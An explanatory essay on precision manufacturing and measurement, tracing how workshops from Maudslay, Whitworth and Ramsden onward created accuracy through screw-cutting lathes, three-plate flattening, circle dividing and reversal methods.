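# Precision manufacturing and measurement as preconditions for new scientific instruments

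## What a new instrument needs from the workshop

Scientific instruments depend on precision manufacturing, the making of parts whose size and shape stay within very small errors. A diffraction grating, for example, is a plate with many thousands of fine parallel grooves. It splits light into its wavelengths because each wavelength leaves the plate at an angle that depends on the distance between grooves. The grooves must be evenly spaced. If some are slightly out of place, light also gathers at angles where a perfect grating would send none, producing false spectra called ghosts. A chemist who finds a faint line beside a strong one therefore has to know whether it came from the sample or from an error in the grating. Newport's *Scattered Light and Stray Light in Diffraction Gratings* reports that mechanically ruled gratings had prominent ghosts until makers began to control their ruling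 engines (the machines that cut the grooves) with measurements by light waves. MKS's *Ruled Diffraction Gratings*, written by a manufacturer with four such engines, states that the carriage carrying the diamond must hold its position to better than a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre).

Ordinary goods depend on exact parts too. In *New Concepts of Precision Dimensional Measurement for Modern Manufacturing*, Swyt (1991), who worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two examples a century apart: small arms with parts alike enough to interchange, and video recorders with parts exact enough for the head to pass over the tape at a microscopic height. He points out that precision is always relative to what competitors can do and to the size of the part. An error of a tenth of a millimetre that would ruin a wristwatch would go unnoticed in a ship's hull.

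### Machine tools and lead screws

A machine tool is a powered machine that shapes solid parts by guiding a tool along a controlled path. A lathe, for example, spins a piece of metal while a cutting tool, clamped to a sliding carriage, moves along it and shaves it down to a cylinder. The straightness of the cylinder depends mostly on the slides that guide the carriage, rather than on the worker's hand and eye, as it would with a file.

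The carriage also has to move by known amounts, and many machines do this with a lead screw, a long threaded rod with a nut fixed to the carriage. Each full turn of the screw moves the carriage by the distance between neighbouring threads. If that distance is 2 mm, a hundredth of a turn moves the carriage 20 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). An operator can therefore turn a dial to make movements too small to make by pushing the carriage by hand. Errors in the screw become errors in the carriage's movement. If the threads are 1% too far apart along some stretch, the carriage travels 1% too far there, and the dial doesn't show the error.

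The dial cannot show the fault because it measures the rotation of the screw, not the position of the cutting edge. *Fundamentals of Errors*, a set of University of Utah lecture notes on machine design, makes the same point about all machine tools. The path of the tool relative to the work determines every dimension of the part, but machine tools monitor their own moving components instead of monitoring that path directly, and any deviation in those components ends up in the part.

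A positioning error in a machine matters far more in some directions than in others. Slocum (2000), in *Understanding and modeling errors in machines*, advises designers to concentrate on the "sensitive" directions and uses the lathe as his illustration. Simple geometry shows the difference for a pin 20 mm across. If the tool stands 10 µm too far from the axis, the pin comes out 20 µm too thick. If the tool instead sits 10 µm too high, along the tangent, the radius grows by only (10 µm)² / (2 × 10 mm), or 5 nanometres. The pin is then 10 nanometres too thick, an error two thousand times smaller than in the first case.

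Swyt breaks measuring machines and machine tools down into the same parts: a frame that fixes the geometry, scales that mark distance along each axis, a moving carriage, and a probe that finds the surface of the object. In a machine tool, a cutter takes the place of the probe. A workshop that learns to make straighter slides or better scales can therefore use them in both kinds of machine.

### Accuracy, repeatability, resolution and tolerance

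Suppose a machinist sets a lathe to turn steel pins 20 mm in diameter and cuts five, all of which measure 20.010 mm. The lathe is repeatable because it produces the same result each time, but it is inaccurate because the pins are 10 µm too wide. The machinist can easily correct this error by moving the tool 5 µm closer to the axis, which takes 10 µm off the diameter.

A second lathe produces pins of 19.990, 20.008, 19.997, 20.010 and 19.995 mm. They average exactly 20 mm, but every pin is off by a different amount, so no single adjustment will help. The worst pins from the two lathes are equally far from 20 mm, but the first lathe is much better because its error is always the same, so the machinist can subtract it.

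The official definitions fit this usage, with some qualifications. The entry on *measurement accuracy* from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), in which eight international organisations agree on the vocabulary of measurement, defines accuracy as the closeness of a measured value to a true value. Under that definition accuracy has no numerical value, and one measurement is more accurate than another if its error is smaller. Workshops attach numbers anyway, and "accurate to 10 µm" means that the errors are no larger than about 10 µm. JCGM's entry on the *repeatability condition of measurement* requires the same procedure, operators, equipment, operating conditions and place, and a short period of time. So five identical pins cut before lunch are weak evidence of how the lathe will cut in the heat of the afternoon. Lecture notes from Seoul National University sort the causes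 of error into the machine, the operation (including tool, workpiece and operator) and the environment, and the last two can easily change between morning and afternoon. Much of what looks like random scatter in the second lathe may have a definite cause that nobody has found yet.

Resolution is the smallest step a machine can make, or the smallest difference an instrument can show. If the first lathe can move its tool only in steps of 2 µm, the machinist cannot make the 5 µm correction. He must choose 4 µm or 6 µm, and the pin comes out at 20.002 or 19.998 mm. Friction is a common cause of coarse steps, because a slide that sticks will then jump. A machine or instrument with fine resolution is not necessarily accurate. Swyt describes a commercial laser interferometer, a device that measures movement by counting wavelengths of light, with a smallest step of about 1.5 nanometres. As an example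 of a manufacturer's accuracy claim for a whole measuring machine, he gives 2 µm plus another 1 µm for every 500 mm of length, which is more than a thousand times coarser.

Tolerance is the error that a design allows in a part. It is specified in the drawing and doesn't depend on the lathe. All five of the first lathe's pins pass as they are if the specification is 20 mm ± 15 µm, but they all fail if the tolerance is tightened to ± 5 µm.

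Slocum gives his students a way to remember three terms by picturing a person telling a story. Accuracy is telling the truth, repeatability is telling the same story each time, and resolution is the amount of detail. "Precision" has a less consistent meaning. Swyt uses it for the closeness of repeated results to one another, which is nearly repeatability, while in everyday speech it also covers accuracy.

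How easily a repeatable error can be corrected depends on its form. Swyt writes the output of a measuring system as

measured length = a + (1 + b) × L + c(L)

where L is the true length, a is a constant offset, b is an error in proportion to length, and c(L) stands for everything else. The same analysis, he notes, applies to machine tools. On the lathe, an error of type a makes every pin 10 µm too thick whatever its diameter. With an error of type b, a 20 mm pin is 10 µm too thick and a 40 mm pin 20 µm. One or two good measurements are enough to find and remove either. An error of type c wanders over the travel of the tool, as it would with a screw that is faulty along one stretch, and the machinist has to measure at many points and keep a table of corrections. The grating has the same division. If all the grooves are evenly spaced but slightly too far apart, the physicist can recalibrate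 with one known wavelength and carry on. Uneven grooves are an error of type c, and no relabelling of the scale will remove the ghosts.

### From a sheet of paper to an atom

The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* gives the accuracy of a lathe by the English engineer Henry Maudslay as several thousandths of an inch, or roughly a tenth of a millimetre. The museum calls the lathe the oldest precision machine tool of industrial capacity in the world. Its accuracy is a convenient top row for a scale of lengths in which each row is about a tenth of the one above.

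| Length | Something about that size | In the workshop or laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm (100 µm) | The thickness of office paper | Error of the lathe of about 1800 (The Henry Ford) |
| 10 µm | The thickness of cling film | Growth of a metre of cast iron warmed by 1 °C (from a figure in Slocum) |
| 1 µm | A bacterium | Error of a commercial measuring machine, 2 µm at best (Swyt's example) |
| 100 nanometres | An influenza virus | Error of NIST's gauge-block calibrations in 1991, 25 to 150 nanometres (Swyt) |
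| 10 nanometres | The thickness of a cell membrane | Error of NIST's calibrations of tiny polymer spheres in 1991 (Swyt) |
| 1 nanometre | A sugar molecule | Wander allowed to a ruling engine's carriage, a few nanometres (MKS) |
| 0.1 nanometre | An atom | Smallest step of an interferometer that NIST had under development in 1991, 0.07 nanometres (Swyt) |

Gauge blocks are the steel or ceramic blocks of known length that workshops use to check their measuring tools. Some rows of the table give errors and others give smallest steps, so the table is a guide to size, not a record of progress. If a sheet of paper were magnified until it was a hundred metres thick, each atom in it would be about as thick as the original sheet. At that scale, the carriage of the ruling engine could stray by only a few millimetres.

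### Shaping, checking and keeping shape

Most obviously, a new instrument needs tools that can shape its parts. For a ruled grating, that means the ruling engine and the parts that go into it. According to MKS, skilled toolmakers shape each diamond to cut the exact groove profile that a grating requires. Making the engine's screw and slides also requires other machines.

Somebody also has to measure the parts. The machinist could easily correct the first lathe only because he already knew that the pins were 10 µm too thick, and to know that he needed a measuring tool with an error well below 10 µm. Metrology, which the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) defines as the science of measurement and its application, includes working out how uncertain each result is. A companion guide on deciding whether an item meets its specification (JCGM, 2012) explains why that uncertainty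 matters. An inspector infers the length of a steel block from the reading on a micrometer closed on it. Because the inference can be wrong, the inspector may scrap a good part or pass a bad one. Inspectors can pass fewer bad parts by accepting only readings well inside the tolerance, but they then scrap more good ones, whereas better measurement reduces both kinds of mistake.

In many products, the parts only have to fit each other. An engine still runs if its piston and cylinder are both slightly too large. Swyt contrasts this with devices such as microwave resonators and X-ray optics, where the laws of physics dictate the dimension and a part has to be close to one particular value. The maker then needs a trustworthy link to the unit of length. Measurement can also lag behind demand. When Swyt wrote, chip manufacturers wanted positions accurate to 50 nanometres over 250 mm, or one part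 in five million, but could not get that accuracy. NIST's machine for calibrating grid plates, which covered up to 600 mm, had an error of 500 nanometres in routine use.

Finally, the materials have to hold their shape after the cutting and measuring are done. The JCGM vocabulary gives the example of a steel rod whose length is measured at 23 °C and has to be corrected to give its length at 20 °C. Slocum calculates that a cast-iron column one metre tall grows by about 5.5 µm if one end is a degree warmer than the other, and by twice that if the whole column warms by a degree. Uneven heating also bends parts. A cast-iron plate a metre square and 0.3 m thick bows by about 1.5 µm when its top and bottom differ by a third of a degree. These estimates are deliberately pessimistic, because iron conducts heat and evens out the difference, but they are far larger than a tolerance of a few nanometres.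 The heat comes from motors, cutting, coolant, sunlight and people. Slocum's advice includes never turning the lights off and keeping the building at one temperature all year.

### The question

A workshop that wants a better lathe has to make it with the lathes, measuring tools and metals it already has. The better lathe can then make parts for better measuring tools, which can help machinists find faults in the next lathe. If engineers had to build each set of tools, or manufacturing generation, with the previous one, how much of that sequence can intelligence shorten? Intelligence here means knowing what to build, choosing the right experiment, and quickly finding the fault in a machine. The machinist with the oversized pins needed a micrometer as well as some of that intelligence.

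## Copying accuracy and creating it: the screw-cutting lathe and the flat plate

Around 1800 most turners still worked at wooden lathes and held the cutting tool by hand. To cut a screw they had to push the tool along at an even speed while the rod turned. No two screws came out alike, and according to Linda Hall Library's *Henry Maudslay* (2019), a nut made for one thread would probably not fit any other. Henry Maudslay made machines for the London lockmaker Joseph Bramah for several years before opening his own workshop in 1797. By about 1800 he had built lathes in which a screw moved the tool.

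### The parts of Maudslay's lathe

English and American Tool Builders' *Henry Maudslay* (1916) describes the first of these lathes. Its bed is a pair of parallel triangular bars about three feet long. A headstock at one end carries the spindle, which grips and turns the rod. The tool sits in a slide rest, a carriage that rides along the bars. A lead screw with four threads to the inch lies between the bars and draws the slide rest along, and gears connect it to the spindle. The Science Museum Group's *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800* records that the slide rest also has a small screw with a graduated dial for setting the depth of the cut.

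Whenever the spindle turns, the lead screw turns too and the tool moves along, so it cuts a helix. The pitch, or distance between neighbouring threads, depends on the gears:

pitch of new screw = pitch of lead screw × (teeth on the spindle's gear ÷ teeth on the lead screw's gear)

With equal gears, the new screw has the same pitch as the lead screw. If the spindle's gear has 20 teeth and the lead screw's has 40, the lead screw makes half a turn for each turn of the rod, and the new screw has half the pitch. A third gear between the two makes both screws turn in the same direction without changing the ratio.

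Maudslay also left a model of a larger lathe, and the Science Museum Group's *Model of screw-cutting lathe with associated tools* explains how two people would have worked it. A labourer turned the rod with a capstan wheel while the machinist watched the depth. Because one pass of the tool cuts only a shallow groove, at the end of the thread the machinist drew the tool back, the labourer reversed the machine, and they cut the same groove a little deeper.

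A more developed lathe of about 1800 had a lead screw with 30 threads to the inch and 28 interchangeable gears, or change wheels, with between 15 and 50 teeth. Pairing 15 teeth on the spindle with 50 on the lead screw gives the finest thread, 30 × 50/15 = 100 to the inch. This matches the finest of the sample screws displayed with the lathe, and the coarsest has 16 threads to the inch. Nobody knows whether the first lathe also had change wheels, because its gears are missing. Battison (1966), in *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, thinks it may have had a single fixed ratio. Its lead screw comes out easily, so Maudslay could have changed the pitch by changing the screw.

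Changing the gears changes the pitch of the thread, but faults in the lead screw still carry over to the work. Badly cut or badly mounted gears add their own errors.

### What Maudslay combined and what he added

Most of the parts of the screw-cutting lathe were old inventions. A German manuscript of 1483, *Das mittelalterliche Hausbuch*, shows a screw-cutting lathe with a lead screw and an adjustable slide for the tool. Jacques Besson published a screw-cutting machine in 1569 that used cords to link the master screw to the work, though Battison doubts that this connection was adequate. A French book of 1741 shows gears in place of cords, and a French slide rest dates from 1772. In 1793 Samuel Bentham patented the idea of using cogged wheels to link the tool's advance to the rotation of the work, but he supplied no drawings.

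*English and American Tool Builders* credits Maudslay with the idea of cutting many pitches from one lead screw by changing the gears. It also mentions a report that Jesse Ramsden, a London instrument maker, had built a lathe with change wheels in 1775, though its author could find no description of one. Ramsden had described such a machine in his 1777 *Description of an Engine for Dividing Mathematical Instruments*. He needed a screw about 1 percent coarser than his guide screw, so he put gears of 198 and 200 teeth between the guide screw and the work, which made the guide screw turn slightly faster. His tool slid along a triangular steel bar, much as Maudslay's did later.

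Ramsden therefore had the slide, the lead screw and a calculated gear ratio twenty years before Maudslay, but in a machine that made only one particular screw. Maudslay's contribution seems to have been the full set of gear wheels and a strong, well-proportioned metal lathe that could cut almost any thread a workshop wanted. This division of credit is provisional. Cantrell and Cookson (2002), in *Henry Maudslay & the Pioneers of the Machine Age*, warn that engineers often reached the same idea independently and that historians have misattributed many developments in machine tools.

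### Two ways to get a cylinder

Battison considers the lathe of 1483 better in one respect than Maudslay's. In the older machine, the lead screw and the work are in line on a single spindle. As the spindle turns in a fixed nut, it moves lengthwise past a stationary tool. Every part of the surface passes the tool at the same distance from the axis, so the work comes out as a true cylinder. Maudslay's tool instead travels along bars, which the maker has to straighten and set parallel to the spindle. The work comes out tapered if the bars point slightly away from the axis, and its outline is bowed if they are. Battison concludes that Maudslay's lathe can only transfer to the work the accuracy that its maker built into it.

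His contrast is sound for the cylinder but not for the thread. A generating process has a geometry that drives errors towards zero without a more accurate master to copy. The lathe of 1483 generates the cylinder this way, though its spindle has to be round and straight where it turns in its supports. It copies the thread from a lead screw, as Maudslay's does, so any unevenness in that screw is reproduced in the work.

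### How copies get worse

Suppose a workshop uses its lead screw to cut a second one, builds a lathe around that, cuts a third, and so on. Let e₀ be the typical error of the first screw and s the typical error that each round of copying adds. A patent of 1884 by Charles Vander Woerd, a former superintendent of the Waltham Watch Company, which Battison quotes, lists some of the causes of s: changes of temperature, and the bending of both the leading screw and the rod. If the new errors are independent of the old ones, they sometimes add and sometimes cancel. Their squares then add up, and after n copies the typical error is

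√(e₀² + n·s²)

With e₀ = 10 µm and s = 5 µm, the error is about 11 µm after one copy, 14 µm after four, 20 µm after twelve and 51 µm after a hundred. If the errors are not independent, and every lathe stretches the thread in the same direction, they add directly and the error reaches 70 µm after twelve copies.

A copy may by chance be more accurate than its master, but the workshop cannot identify it without another way of checking. It can, however, make every copy directly from the best master, so that none is a copy of a copy. Workshops did this with their flat reference plates. The Chest of Books manual *Finishing Of Surface Plates* treats secondary and tertiary standards as more or less liable to defect, and allows only about three rubs on the primary one to avoid wearing it. Copying from the best master slows the loss of accuracy, but it does not explain where the first good plate came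 from.

### Three plates

A workshop needs flat plates for checking the slides of its machines, among other things. If a mechanic rubs two plates together and removes the high spots until they touch everywhere, one may still be slightly domed and the other slightly hollow. Working three plates against each other in pairs until every pair matches rules out domes and hollows, though not necessarily other errors.

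Let a be the height by which the middle of plate A stands above its rim, with a negative value for a hollow, and let b and c be the same for plates B and C. Two plates fit when the dome of one fills the hollow of the other, so if every pair fits,

a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0.

The first two equations give a = −b and c = −b, so a = c. The third then gives 2a = 0, so all three heights are zero and the plates are flat.

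To make a flat plate, the mechanic coats one plate thinly with colouring matter and rubs another over it. The colour marks the places that touch, and he scrapes those down. *Instructions For Originating Straight Edges And Trial Plates Or Planometers*, by the London lathe maker Charles Holtzapffel, sets out a routine in which two plates are fitted together and a third acts as "arbiter". Suppose plate A is domed by 8 µm and plate B by 4 µm. The mechanic takes 6 µm off the middle of each, which leaves A domed by 2 µm and B hollow by 2 µm, so they fit. He then scrapes the third plate, C, to fit A, which makes C hollow by 2 µm as well. When he tries C on B, he finds a gap of 4 µm in the middle, twice the error of either plate. Since both plates have the same fault, he takes 2 µm off the rim of each, and both are flat. A now rocks on either of them until he takes the last 2 µm off its middle.

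Real scraping is never so exact, and Holtzapffel expects to repeat the routine several times, but no step requires a flat plate to start with. The thickness of the colour, the fineness of the scraper and the stiffness of the iron limit the accuracy. Plates can bend under their own weight, so Holtzapffel wants deep ribs on the back. He prefers Joseph Whitworth's three-point design to one with four feet, because three points always support the plate in the same way, however uneven the bench is.

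Once a workshop has made three good plates, it should put one away and use it only to make or correct others. Holtzapffel remarks that copying a good standard is far less trouble than originating three. Generating the three plates gives an e₀ close to zero, and careful copying then spreads that accuracy around the shop.

### The twist that survives

The proof above has a gap, because it considers only domes and hollows. A plate can also be twisted, with two opposite corners high and the other two low. If x and y are distances from the centre parallel to the sides, the height of such a plate is t·x·y, where t is the amount of twist. The surface is straight along every line parallel to a side, so a straight-edge laid that way does not reveal the twist.

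To bring two plates face to face, the mechanic has to turn one over, which swaps its left and right. A dome looks the same after this swap, but a twist changes sign, since t·(−x)·y = −t·x·y. For twists, then, the three fitting conditions are

t_A − t_B = 0, t_B − t_C = 0 and t_A − t_C = 0.

Any three plates with the same twist satisfy them. The plates fit in every pairing and none of them is flat.

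Ash demonstrates this with three squares of paper in *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*. Each square is marked H, for high, in the upper left and lower right corners, and L, for low, in the other two. When two squares are laid side by side and one is folded onto the other like a closing book, every H lands on an L. If one square is first turned through 90 degrees, H lands on H and L on L, so real plates would touch only at two corners. Algebraically, the quarter turn changes the sign of one plate's twist, and the condition becomes t_A + t_B = 0. Together with t_A = t_B, this makes both twists zero.

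Some more complicated saddles do survive the quarter turn, although Ash tried to find one, failed, and believed he had a rough proof that none existed. Ai and Wyant (1993), in *Absolute testing of flats by using even and odd functions*, analysed the same problem for optical flats, the very flat pieces of glass that opticians compare using light waves. They split each surface into parts according to symmetry, and only the part that changes sign under both left-right and top-bottom reflection escapes the ordinary three-flat comparison. Around any circle on the plate, that part is a sum of waves, sin 2θ, sin 4θ, sin 6θ and so on, where θ is the angle around the circle. A quarter turn exposes sin 2θ, the simple twist, but leaves sin 4θ, which has four high places and four low ones, unchanged. Exposing sin 4θ takes a turn of 45 degrees, and exposing sin 8θ takes one of 22.5 degrees.

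Each further rotation removes half of the remaining unknown terms, so some always remain, but on a smooth surface the higher terms are small. Ai and Wyant stopped at 45 degrees, with six measurements in all. Their flattest piece varied by about a thirtieth of a wavelength of light from its highest point to its lowest. The main limit on their accuracy came from changes in the surroundings and the flats themselves during the long series of measurements and handling, rather than from the missing terms.

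Early nineteenth-century workshops probably caught most twists without this theory. Holtzapffel told mechanics to apply the straight-edge "in all directions", including obliquely, which would reveal a twist because the diagonals of a twisted plate are curved. James Nasmyth, Maudslay's assistant, praised his employer's surfaces as neither convex, concave nor "cross-winding" (twisted).

### Who devised the three-plate method

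Whitworth usually gets the credit for making truly flat plates. In his own account, reproduced in Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth*, the best earlier surfaces were planed and then ground, and "were never true". He replaced grinding with scraping, realised that two plates could match without being flat if one was domed and the other hollow, and "got over this difficulty by taking a third surface". Grace's Guide places this work in the 1830s, after he had worked for Maudslay.

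Nasmyth gave a different account. According to *English and American Tool Builders*, Maudslay's men made their plates three at a time, rubbed each against the others, and removed the last high points with hard steel scrapers. Nasmyth called the method "a very old mechanical 'dodge'". The Science Museum Group's *Two Whitworth surface plates 6" x 4" in box* supports his account, describing Whitworth as following Maudslay.

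Nasmyth's evidence may not be reliable on this point. Cantrell and Cookson date his arrival at Maudslay's to 1829 and place Whitworth there around 1826, so the methods Nasmyth saw may already have included Whitworth's improvements. The same book also criticises Nasmyth for writing Whitworth out of the history. However, an admiring obituary of Whitworth in the journal *Engineering* in 1887 conceded that others had proposed the true plane before him. None of these sources names an inventor. Most likely, matching three plates was older than Whitworth and perhaps older than Maudslay, and Whitworth made scraping with colour the normal way to do it and persuaded the trade to adopt it.

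### Dividing a circle

Navigators and astronomers found positions by measuring angles, so they needed instruments with accurately divided circles. The divisions of a circle can be checked without an outside standard because they must add up to 360 degrees. If an instrument maker divides a circle into 240 parts and finds, by comparing them with one another, that they are all equal, each must be exactly 1.5 degrees. The divisions of a ruler, however, can all be equal and still be 1% too long.

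Ramsden used this property in his dividing engine, a machine for marking the scales of instruments such as sextants. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Ramsden's Machine*, from 1797, reprints the description he gave on oath in return for £615 from the Commissioners of Longitude. The main part is a horizontal wheel 45 inches across with 2,160 teeth on its rim. A screw engages the teeth, and six turns move the wheel one degree. A dial on the screw has 60 divisions, each representing ten arc seconds of the wheel's rotation (an arc second is 1/3,600 of a degree). The operator fixes a sextant to the wheel, then repeatedly turns the screw by the right amount and scribes a line.

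The wheel's accuracy depended on the spacing of its teeth, and Ramsden had no better wheel to copy. He drew a circle on the rim, divided it into five parts, divided each part into three, and then halved the spaces four times. This gave 240 spaces, each to hold nine teeth. He was afraid of errors in dividing by five and three, so he drew another circle and divided it only by halving. The two sets of marks were supposed to agree at every 135th tooth, and he found no noticeable difference between them.

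To cut the teeth, Ramsden notched a hardened screw so that it worked like a saw, pressed it against the rim and turned it nine times. Then he released it, set the wheel exactly to the next mark and cut the next nine teeth. Resetting at every mark stopped errors from accumulating around the circle. If the rim had been a whole tooth too long, an error of ten arc minutes, each of the 240 spaces would have been out by only 2.5 arc seconds. After three rounds, he let the screw run continuously, about 300 times around the wheel. Because it always touched several teeth at once, and moved on to new ones as it turned, it gradually evened out the differences between neighbours. Ramsden claimed that this reduced the teeth to "a perfect equality".

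Grace's Guide's *Jesse Ramsden* gives errors of up to three arc seconds for his first engine, of about 1766, and a claimed error below one arc second for the 45-inch engine completed in 1774. At the rim of the larger wheel, one arc second is about 2.8 µm. The Henry Ford puts the accuracy of Maudslay's production lathe, built a generation later, at about a tenth of a millimetre, more than thirty times coarser. The comparison is rough, because Ramsden's figure is a claim about the position of a wheel and Maudslay's concerns finished parts. As far as anyone knows, Ramsden turned his wheel on a wooden lathe with hand-held tools, so the accuracy of its teeth must have come mainly from the method.

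His agreement with the Commissioners also required him to train others, and he published full details. Even with those details, few craftsmen had the skill, patience and materials to build another, according to Grace's Guide.

### The first good lead screw

A screw has no such natural check. Its threads can be unevenly spaced, or evenly spaced but too far apart. To make a screw without a better one to copy, a workman needed another way to produce steady forward motion. Holtzapffel's *On Originating Screws* describes several. The simplest was to wrap a paper triangle around a cylinder and file along the paper's sloping edge. At the Soho works in Birmingham, Anthony Robinson used paper to mark out a screw seven feet long, cut it roughly with a chisel and file, and then cast a soft metal nut around it. The nut guided the cutters that finished the thread.

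Maudslay preferred to use a curved knife, which he pressed at a slight angle against a cylinder of wood or soft metal mounted so that it could turn. As the cylinder turned, the slanting cut drove the knife and the cylinder past each other, and a separate tool cut the thread. The thread follows a sloping line wrapped around the cylinder, so its pitch equals π × diameter × tan(angle of the knife). For four threads to the inch on a rod 25 mm in diameter, the knife must slant by about 4.6 degrees.

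An error of one arc minute (a sixtieth of a degree) in that angle changes the pitch by almost 0.4%, but the change is the same on every turn, so it is easy to correct. An even pitch matters more. Maudslay made hundreds of screws in this way, and according to Holtzapffel, many of them agreed remarkably well.

Maudslay chose the best screw and worked to improve it. Holtzapffel, in *Maudslay's Methods Of Originating Screws*, recounts that Maudslay reversed the guide screw end for end and used different parts of it in succession. He also geared two guide screws together and joined their nuts with a bar, so that the middle of the bar moved by the average of the two nuts' movements. If the errors of two screws are independent and typically of size s, the error of the average is s/√2, or about 0.7s. Copying from several imperfect masters at once can therefore improve accuracy.

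Eventually Maudslay had a brass screw about seven feet long that differed from its nominal length by less than a sixteenth of an inch (1.6 mm). Taking the error as one part in a thousand, Holtzapffel calculates that correcting it with change wheels would have required gears of 1,000 and 999 teeth. Maudslay used a sloping bar instead. As the slide rest travelled, one end of a lever followed the bar while the other shifted the tool by a tenth as much. Setting the bar five-eighths of an inch out of parallel over the full travel would shorten the tool's movement by a sixteenth of an inch, offsetting the screw's excess length. A straight bar spreads the correction evenly, so it could correct the overall length but not uneven threads.

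Ramsden had found another way to make a screw even, by deriving its accuracy from a divided wheel. Grace's Guide reports that, for a later engine that divided straight scales, he built a lathe in which a large toothed wheel wound a thin steel band onto its hub, and the band pulled the tool along. The shaft that drove the wheel also turned the rod being cut, and the band moved evenly if the wheel did. To set the pitch, Ramsden marked two dots exactly five inches apart on the tool slide and watched them pass under a microscope. He gradually reduced the hub's diameter until 600 turns of the shaft carried the slide from one dot to the other.

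John Barton, a friend of Maudslay, also drove his tool with a chain or band, though its stretching introduced errors. By 1810 he and Maudslay had each made a screw 15 inches long, of the same pitch but by different methods. The screws matched along their whole length when placed side by side, and both men considered them perfect. They gave the screws to the instrument maker Edward Troughton, who set up two microscopes of the sort that astronomers used for reading their divided circles. He fixed the distance between the microscopes and compared groups of 20, 50 or 100 threads from different parts of each screw. According to Holtzapffel, he found them "full of all kinds of errors". Some stretches were coarser than others, and in places the thread was "drunk", meaning that its slope wavered. These errors were too small to see with the naked eye when the screws were first compared.

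Both men went back to work, and Holtzapffel reports that they eventually succeeded. One of Maudslay's best screws was five feet long, with 50 threads to the inch. Its main use was dividing scales for astronomical and other measuring instruments, with lines so fine they could be seen only through a microscope.

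## How a machine can make parts more accurate than itself

A machine can make parts more accurate than itself if its errors are corrected before they reach the work. Maudslay's long brass screw was too long by about one part in a thousand, yet his lathe could use it to cut screws of the right length, because a sloping bar shifted the tool slightly as it travelled. To make this correction without a better screw, Maudslay needed to know the size of the error, and the error had to be the same on every pass.

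For the same reason, the lathe that cut every pin 10 µm too thick was easy to correct, but the lathe whose pins varied was not. On this argument, the lasting limit on a machine is its repeatability, not its accuracy. Most specialists seem to agree. *Design for Precision*, a 1998 survey by Schellekens, Rosielle and colleagues, concludes that precision engineers give repeatability the highest priority. But a machinist can subtract an error only if he has measured it, and a workshop that owns the best machine in the country has nothing more accurate to measure it with.

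### Reversal

A carpenter who doesn't trust his spirit level faces a small version of this problem. He puts the level on a shelf, notes where the bubble settles, then turns the level end for end. If the shelf is horizontal but the level is faulty, the bubble now settles towards the opposite end of the shelf, whereas if the level is good and the shelf slopes, it settles towards the same end as before. The trade magazine Cutting Tool Engineering describes the general method, called reversal, as measuring the same thing twice while changing the sign of the unwanted error, so that the error cancels when the two results are added.

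Kurfess (2002), in *Precision Manufacturing*, explains how to measure the straightness of a machine tool's slide. The mechanic mounts a straightedge, a bar with one nearly straight side, on the machine's table, parallel to the direction of travel. A stationary probe touches that side and records how far it moves in or out as the table slides past. The side can move because the bar is not quite straight or because the table does not travel in quite a straight line, and a single run cannot separate the two errors.

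For the second run, the mechanic rolls the bar over about its long axis, so that the same side now faces the opposite edge of the table, and moves the probe across to meet it. A bump on the bar pushes the probe in by the same amount as before. A sideways drift of the table has the opposite effect, because a table that drifted towards the probe in the first run now drifts away from it. If P is the error of the bar at some point along its length, and S is the error of the slide there, then

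first reading = P + S

second reading = P − S

If the bar error is 3 µm and the slide error is 2 µm, the readings are 5 µm and 1 µm. The mechanic can calculate the bar error as half the sum of the readings and the slide error as half their difference. He does the same at every other point. Where the readings are −1 µm and 3 µm, the bar error is 1 µm and the slide error is −2 µm. The method doesn't require an accurate bar, an accurate slide, or a better reference. The mechanic can now use the bar, together with its table of errors, to check other machines.

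Kurfess lists two assumptions: the slide's error repeats, and the probe measures displacement accurately. If the slide is out by 2 µm in the first run but by 2.4 µm in the second, the readings are 5 and 0.6 µm, and the mechanic calculates 2.8 µm for the bar instead of 3. His result is wrong by half of the change between runs. The calculation cannot reveal this error, but repeating the whole procedure several times would show the scatter.

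Robert Donaldson's version for spindles, which Kurfess also describes, separates the wandering of a rotating spindle from the unevenness of the test ball mounted on it. The mechanic records one full turn, then rotates both the ball and the probe 180 degrees relative to the spindle's starting position and records another. The equations are the same, with an angle in place of a distance. If the spindle runs on ball or roller bearings, he must wind it back a full turn before the second recording so that the balls or rollers start in the same places and the spindle follows the same path. The correction is also valid only for the turn he measured.

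In principle the size of the spindle's error doesn't matter, since the method removes it. But Kurfess's rule of thumb is that the spindle should wander by only about a tenth of the roundness error the mechanic wants to measure. He doesn't explain the rule, but the reason is probably that a spindle that wanders a long way seldom repeats its error exactly.

### What reversal cannot find

*Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys the many techniques for measuring parts accurately without an externally calibrated object, and describes their limits. Evans's ASPE tutorial, *Reversals and Error Separation*, covers flatness, squareness, straightness, level, angle and scale divisions. Most of the techniques need only simple algebra and trigonometry. As in the three-plate method, each arrangement of the parts gives the mechanic another equation, and he needs at least as many independent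 equations as there are unknown errors.

Rearranging parts does not reveal an error that has the same effect in every arrangement. Three plates, for example, can match in every pairing and still be twisted. Turning one plate by 90 degrees exposes the twist, but no rearrangement can establish the length of a metre.

Hocken and Borchardt, of the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), show in *On Characterizing Measuring Machine Geometry* (1979) how to find errors in a machine that measures positions along two axes, x and y. The operator measures a plate carrying an array of small balls, turns the plate by 90 degrees and measures it again. A row of balls that lay along x now lies along y. If the row measures 250.000 mm on the x scale and 249.997 mm on the y scale, the scales disagree by 3 µm. The operator can also use the two sets of readings to check whether the axes are at right angles.

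The two sets of readings do not show which scale is right. Hocken and Borchardt tried three sets of equations, one attributing the error to the x scale, one to the y scale and one splitting it between them, and proved that all three predict the same relation between the readings. They write that the true scale is "decided by law rather than nature". Reversal can make a machine straight, square and consistent, but fixing its absolute length requires a comparison with the official metre, perhaps through a laser of known wavelength.

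### Error maps

A carriage on a slide should move in only one direction, but its motion can be off in six ways. It can travel too far or not far enough, drift sideways, drift up or down, and tilt about any of three axes. A machine with three slides therefore has 18 errors, and Kurfess adds three more for the angles between the slides, making 21. Most of these errors change as the carriages move. For centuries the only remedy was to make every slide as close to perfect as possible.

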